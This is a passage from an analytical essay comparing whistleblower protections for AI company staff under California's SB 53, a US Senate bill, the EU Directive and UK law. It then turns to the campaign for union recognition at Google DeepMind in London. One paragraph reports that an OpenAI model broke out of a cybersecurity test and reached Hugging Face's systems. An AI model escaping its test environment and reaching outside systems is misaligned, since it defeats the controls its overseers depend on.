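An employee who foresees 49 deaths is therefore unprotected, as LawAI points out. So is one who foresees hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or a huge cyberattack that a person directs. Nobody can predict the number of victims of a new technology that precisely, so a careful employee may decide that she doesn't know enough to claim protection.

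The California definition has one advantage over UK law, because a risk can be foreseeable and material without being more likely than not. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% could therefore meet the California test but not the UK one.

The Senate bill sets no casualty threshold. It covers any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues write that American law has used this phrase for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who saw this coming could plausibly have called it a substantial and specific danger, though she could hardly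 have predicted 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The bill still requires her to believe that the company has failed to respond properly. This requirement is reasonable if managers are already fixing the fault, but she and the company could disagree about whether a plan to fix it next year is good enough.

The EU Directive protects reports of legal breaches rather than reports of danger in general. Breaches include conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Many warnings about grave AI risks could still qualify, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A company that ignores a grave danger may well be breaking the Act.

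Both laws in force have gaps around lawful military work. SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Although Alex Turner worked in California, SB 53 would have been of little use to him if he had reported the dangers of the Pentagon contract. Staff who think a lawful contract is wrong mainly need the first part of a right to warn, the freedom to criticise. A disclosure rule for them would be hard to draft without also letting any employee publish any contract they disliked.

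### Who can receive it, and how much they can be told

All three models let an employee go to the authorities without telling her employer first. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague responsible for dealing with the problem. LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, but the Senate bill names them.

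The recipient of a warning also needs the power to act on it. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law. An employee could follow SB 53 and receive its full protection, and the company could still release the model.

Neither American text protects her if she then tells the public, even if people are in immediate danger. The Directive normally protects her if she has first reported to an authority and it has failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She does not have to report and wait if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

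This is the best of the arrangements. Officials get the first chance to deal with most problems, but they know the public may find out if they do nothing. The signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted something similar, with confidential information going to the public only as a last resort.

The Directive also has a fairly good rule on how much she can reveal. She can disclose confidential information, including a trade secret, if she reasonably believes that this is necessary to expose the breach. She could hand over a test result and the emails in which managers agreed to hide it, but not the model's source code if she had no reason to think it was needed to expose the breach. She would get no immunity for hacking into a colleague's account to obtain the emails.

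### What retaliation costs

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her concerns played no part in the firing. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell from the public facts whether the firing was retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove.

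The outcome of such a dispute depends a lot on who has to prove what. Under SB 53, an employee must show that her report probably contributed to the decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. The Senate bill borrows a similar rule from a law protecting airline whistleblowers. Under the Directive, an employee only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it acted for other reasons.

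The penalties vary much more. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, LawAI notes, although SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking its other rules. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The employee can also sue for damages, and a court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The Senate bill would give her the job back and twice her lost pay. If she earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work, the company would owe her $1.2 million before legal costs.

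A right to warn also has to deal with contracts that deter people from using it. SB 53 forbids companies from entering into any contract that stops covered employees from making the reports it protects, whereas UK law only makes such a term void. The Californian law also requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed this notice requirement despite her broader criticism of the law. Such notices would help with one of the main problems at DeepMind, where staff may believe an overbroad clause is enforceable as written.

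But SB 53 does not ban non-disparagement clauses. A company could still ask Californian staff never to criticise it in public, as long as the clause exempted reports to the authorities and the other recipients on the list.

### One suppressed result under two laws

Suppose a large AI company asks an evaluator on its safety team to test a new model before release. She finds that in nine of 40 attempts, people with no training in chemistry got workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Her manager removes the result, and the company claims in its published safety report that testers found no such ability. The company then releases the model in America and Europe.

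In San Francisco, she is almost certainly a covered employee, because testing for this kind of danger is her job. She can report a catastrophic risk, since the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill more than 50 people. She can also report the safety report, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The second report is easier to make because she only has to compare two documents, not estimate how many people might die.

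Suppose an employee sends two documents to California's attorney general in March, and the company dismisses her in May, citing poor performance. If her last three appraisals were excellent, the company will struggle to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But if the attorney general does nothing and the employee gives the documents to a newspaper in June, SB 53 does not protect that disclosure, and the company could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

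**In Paris**, a colleague with the same evidence would report a breach of the AI Act, which requires the company to assess and reduce this type of risk. She could send the documents straight to the AI Office. If it took no appropriate action in time, she could go to a newspaper. She might not have to wait, because a model already on sale that can help people make a nerve agent looks like an imminent danger. She would have the same protection if she were a contractor, while a contractor in San Francisco would probably have none.

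An evaluator in London could send the same report through the AI Office's channel, but she would have to rely on UK law if her employer retaliated. Because the AI Office is not a prescribed person, she would have to meet much the same conditions to be protected as if she had gone to the press.

### Objections

AI companies spend billions of dollars on research, and a competitor could learn a great deal from leaked trade secrets. But the information that shows a danger is usually different from the information that makes a model valuable. An evaluator who reports that a model helped nine out of 40 people make a nerve agent gives competitors little they can use, and doesn't need to reveal the training methods, which would help them far more.

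The law can also keep warnings confidential. In California, whistleblowers' reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing the reports with other agencies. Since 2016, US federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. This doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal, so an AI law would need to protect those too.

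The objection that a warning could reveal security-sensitive details is stronger than the one about trade secrets, because the harm would fall on the public. The prompts that produced the nerve agent instructions are the evaluator's best evidence, but others could use them to get the same instructions. She can give the prompts to a regulator and tell the public only the result, though criminals would still learn which model to try.

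The risk that a public warning will help criminals exploit a fault is a good reason to require staff to warn a competent authority first, unless there is no time, but not to ban public warnings altogether. Publicity does little harm once the company has fixed the fault. If the fault remains and the authority will not act, customers and governments need to know about it, because criminals may find it without any help.

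An employee may misread a test or raise an alarm for partisan reasons, and a false alarm can delay a useful product or drive away a company's customers. Requiring employees to reasonably believe that their warnings are true filters out some mistakes, and sending most warnings to specialists filters out more. The EU Whistleblower Directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report or publish false information. No rule can protect only correct warnings, because nobody knows which warnings are correct when the employee has to decide whether to speak.

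The worry about partisanship has some basis, because several of Google's critics also oppose its military customers for moral or political reasons. An evaluator who hates the Pentagon might be quicker to see danger in a model it uses. But her motives do not change the test result, which a regulator can check. The regulator would be foolish to ignore nine successful attempts because the person who counted them went to a protest. A warning that depends on trusting her judgement deserves more caution, and a right to warn need not protect it as strongly as it protects evidence.

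A right to warn could make staff and managers less candid. Staff may write less down if a colleague can later pass their emails to a journalist. Managers might also show test results to fewer people, or stop running tests that could embarrass them. That would be a serious problem, since the risks those tests would have revealed could go unnoticed.

Part of the answer is to protect disclosures of evidence about a danger, but not gossip about who said what in a meeting. The law can also require the tests. SB 53 already makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and report serious incidents to the state. LawAI notes that the law also gives companies a reason to be more open with staff, because an employee who knows that her company has reported an incident has no need to report it herself. But companies worried about disclosures could still restrict who sees the raw results,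 so a right to warn may reduce candour somewhat.

One argument is that internal channels are enough. Google points staff to its own, where the company can look into a mistaken concern without alarming anyone. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates on the investigation and report to directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the employee's report.

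LawAI found weaknesses even in this fairly demanding version. A company could still legally try to identify an anonymous employee, and it could have its own lawyers, who have to serve the company, run the channel. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, so someone with a sincere but badly supported worry could follow the procedure exactly and lose her job for it.

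Even a well-run internal channel would be of little use to the evaluator if senior managers had approved the removal of her nerve agent result. A company is also more likely to investigate properly if it knows that the employee can report the problem elsewhere. A right to warn should therefore include a good internal channel and encourage people to use it, without making it the only one.

### What Google could grant by itself

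Google could give its London staff most of these protections without waiting for Parliament. It could release everyone from the ban on criticism and promise, in a binding document, not to sue or discipline anyone who discloses a serious danger under agreed rules. Those rules could use the Senate bill's description of a danger and the Directive's stages for going public, and cover contractors and former staff.

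Google could make up for the lack of a prescribed person for AI by authorising staff to report to the AI Security Institute, if the institute agreed to receive the reports. Section 43C of the Employment Rights Act 1996 would then treat a qualifying disclosure to the institute as one made to Google, so the stricter conditions for disclosures to outsiders would not apply.

Google cannot use a contract with its staff to waive its customers' rights to confidentiality or release anyone from the Official Secrets Acts, which could matter a great deal for military work. It also cannot make another lab hire someone who has used the right to warn. Staff would also need a way to make sure Google kept to the contract, which is hard for one engineer to do alone.

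## What a recognised union could win

A union could hold Google to its promises for longer than any one engineer could, and could negotiate changes to contracts that individuals have to accept as written. Some DeepMind staff in London want Google to recognise two unions, which would mean accepting their right to bargain for a group of workers. If an employer refuses, unions can seek that right without its consent through a UK procedure called statutory recognition. The procedure can make Google negotiate about a few subjects, but the non-disparagement clause is almost certainly not one of them.

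### The campaign

The unions are Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers. They had previously campaigned across Google's whole UK workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023 and complaints about pay and disciplinary procedures. *CAC Outcome* (2025) records the unions' application concerning Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that runs statutory recognition. In May 2026, Google told Nolan that it still had no recognised union at DeepMind or Google UK.

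The DeepMind campaign, by contrast, began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped its pledge on AI weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. In May 2026 CWU members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98% were in favour. The wider staff did not vote, although several headlines reported that DeepMind staff had voted to unionise. The result is weak evidence of what their colleagues think, because people who have already joined a union will usually want their employer to recognise it, and no turnout figure was given.

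The unions then wrote to Google. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the workers' demands: an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the old pledge, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The non-disparagement clause was not on the list. Sofia Liguori resigned and drew attention to it only in October.

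Google rejected the unions' request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. A spokesperson said the company had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, Reuters, 2026). The unions had a strong reason to accept the offer, because under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* a union that rejects a prompt proposal to involve Acas cannot then take its request to the committee.

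The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google's labour relations staff had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the committee.

The ballot had not taken place by 5 December, and nobody had announced a date. The organisers told colleagues to expect it in the coming months. Steinhorn writes that the union would negotiate for 1,200 London employees, while Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles. If the unions win, they will represent everyone in the group, including people who never join a union.

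### What Prospect agreed with Google

On 2 November a third union, Prospect, announced an access agreement with Google. Prospect can now talk to UK staff in person and online, and hold recruitment sessions in Google's offices (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement does not oblige Google to bargain with Prospect.

Google said it made the agreement to comply with a law that took effect on 30 October. Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026) explains that the law lets unions enter workplaces to meet, represent, recruit and organise workers, but not to organise industrial action. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that employers that keep refusing access can face fines of up to £500,000. Prospect hopes to sign up enough of Google's about 7,000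 UK staff to seek recognition later.

If Google voluntarily recognised Prospect, that could block the other two unions' DeepMind application, because the committee generally cannot accept an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for any of the same workers. There is no sign that Google plans to do this, and an access agreement alone would not block the application.

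### From application to bargaining

The committee first decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the workers in the proposed group must belong to the unions, or 120 people in a group of 1,200. Until April 2026 the unions would also have had to show that most of the group probably wanted recognition, usually with a petition. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that requirement, as the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) explains. Ministers can also cut the 10% threshold to as little as 2%, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Trade Union Recognition*.

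The committee has ten working days to decide, though it can extend the deadline. For an application received on 12 November, the deadline was 26 November. No decision had been publicly reported by 5 December.

The next step is to settle the bargaining unit, the group of workers the unions would negotiate for. The two sides normally get 20 working days to agree on it with the committee's help. If they can't, the committee decides. It did so in 13 cases in the year to March 2026, and chose the union's proposal in nine of them.

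The choice of bargaining unit can decide whether the application succeeds. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 researchers and engineers in a proposed unit, or 12%, are union members. If Google persuaded the committee to add 500 managers and sales staff, none of them members, membership would drop to 8% and the application would fail. The CWU's technology branch has been in a similar dispute over staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on how to treat managers, and the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

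Unions can then ask for recognition without a ballot if more than half of the unit are members. The committee recognised unions this way in 16 cases in 2025–26 and held 11 ballots. The DeepMind organisers expect a ballot, which suggests they have not signed up half the staff. However, the committee can sometimes order a ballot even when a union has a majority.

To win a ballot, the unions need more votes for recognition than against. Under the old rules, the votes in favour also had to come from at least 40% of the whole unit. In a unit of 1,200 people, that meant at least 480 votes, so a result of 300 to 200 in favour would have failed under the old rules but would succeed now. The committee's notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), dates the change to 6 April, so it covers the November application.

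Under the change, staff who don't vote no longer help the employer. But the organisers told Steinhorn they still want more than half of the office to take part. This is sensible, because a union that won with 300 votes out of 1,200 would have a legal right to bargain but might struggle to convince Google that the staff supported it.

Unions can still lose a bid for recognition. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the CWU was not entitled to recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge. The union applied in May 2025 and got the decision in June 2026, so the DeepMind case could also take a long time. A union that loses must normally wait three years before applying again for the same group of workers.

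If the unions win, they and Google have to agree on a method of bargaining, including who meets and how often. If the two sides can't agree, the committee can impose a method, which a court can enforce. Google would then have to meet the unions and discuss their claims, but it would not have to accept any of them.

### Must Google bargain over the clause?

Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind argues that, legally, they can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. For statutory recognition, the 1992 Act defines collective bargaining as negotiations about "pay, hours and holidays". If Steinhorn reports the argument accurately, it is slightly too narrow because it leaves out ordinary pay, but it is otherwise right about what the law can force Google to discuss.

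But the Act also lets the two sides add any other subject, before or after recognition. Google could lawfully bargain over military work now, so refusing would be its own choice. The unions knew about the limit when they campaigned across Google UK. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* calls for bargaining on those three subjects, and the campaign's FAQ includes the question of whether they are too limiting.

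Judges have interpreted the three subjects fairly broadly. The airline Jet2 refused to negotiate with its pilots' union about rosters, arguing that it had to discuss only contractual rights. In *British Airline Pilots' Association v Jet2.com* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that bargaining over hours could include rostering. But a promise not to criticise Google, unlike a roster, does not affect an engineer's hours or pay.

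Elsewhere, the 1992 Act defines collective bargaining more broadly, to include all terms and conditions of employment. That definition would cover the clause, but the rules on statutory recognition expressly replace it with the narrower one. The unions would therefore need Google's agreement to negotiate over the clause.

The union could still raise the non-disparagement clause during pay talks, for example by offering to accept a smaller rise if Google deleted it. Google could refuse to discuss the offer, but it has little reason to defend a lifelong ban that it no longer asks new recruits to accept.

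The law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not a legally enforceable contract unless it is in writing and states that it is meant to be one, as Old Square Chambers' *Recognition and the law* (2020) explains. If Google only agreed with the unions to stop using the non-disparagement clause and later changed its mind, the unions might be unable to sue. They should therefore insist that Google amend each employee's contract, so that employees could rely on the change in court themselves.

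Former employees would not automatically benefit, because they are no longer in the bargaining unit. The unions could ask Google to release them by deed as part of the same deal, but Google would again be free to refuse.

An unrecognised union can also help its members. Unions often pay for legal advice and representation in disputes about work, which could remove much of the financial risk of publishing a criticism. An employee would need to check that the union's help covered a lawsuit from a former employer, and she might have to stay a member after leaving Google.

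### Refusing military work

The organisers want staff to be able to refuse some projects for ethical reasons, especially work on technology that lets armed forces automate killing. This would be a smaller concession for Google than cancelling its military contracts, since the company could keep its customers and give the work to someone else.

A right to refuse work would be easiest to use for an engineer whose manager asked her to build a targeting tool. It would help a researcher who improves Gemini's general reasoning much less, because hospitals and armies may use the same model. She could avoid helping the army only by refusing to work on Gemini at all, and Google would be very unlikely to agree to that.

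If Google refused to negotiate, the unions could ballot their members on a strike. They could do this without recognition, but a strike has legal protection only if it is mainly about matters such as working conditions or terms of employment. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work.

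The DeepMind staff's demand for a right of refusal closely resembles Lord Denning's example. But in a later House of Lords case, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a new contract term. A strike for the right to refuse military projects might therefore be lawful, while one to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably would not be. The unions would have a stronger legal case for a strike over the non-disparagement clause, because it is already a term of their members' employment.

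### How much leverage do the researchers have?

The people Steinhorn interviewed believe Google cannot easily replace the London researchers. They say its human resources team worries about people leaving and that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years. Steinhorn adds that AI changes so fast that Google might already have replaced a model by the time new staff finished training on it. Liguori argues that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need continuous work.

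These campaigners have an incentive to sound confident, but DeepMind's own behaviour partly supports them. It pays people to sit out long non-competes, which it would be unlikely to do if it could easily replace them.

But being hard to replace doesn't necessarily help a union. A researcher whom every lab wants can ask for more money or leave, so she may see no need to strike for her colleagues. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, so staff elsewhere could probably keep Gemini running during a strike in London. A long strike would be more damaging, because it would delay research while competitors kept working.

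DeepMind staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. Google could find these hard to detect, since research often produces nothing for months. But anyone who withheld work without a lawful union ballot would risk dismissal.

Current and former employees told Fortune that staff had lost bargaining power since the Maven protest in 2018 because of cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry. In July 2026, union leaders gave Google's executives a petition with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Slightly more people signed it than signed the Maven petition, but they were asking Google to protect their jobs. People who fear losing their jobs may be keener to join a union but less willing to risk a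 strike over ethics.

The London researchers may not stay scarce either. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to unionise now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. If they are right about automation and the union takes two years to win recognition, its members may have much less power by then than they do today.

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and came from making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. By that measure, the removal of the clause should be much easier to win than the military demands. Google would lose revenue and goodwill in Washington if it cancelled the Pentagon contract, but it would lose almost nothing by deleting a clause that it has promised not to enforce. Google made that promise without recognising any union, and some employees think that bad publicity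 has made managers more cautious with the organisers. Google could well drop the clause before the unions have any right to negotiate.
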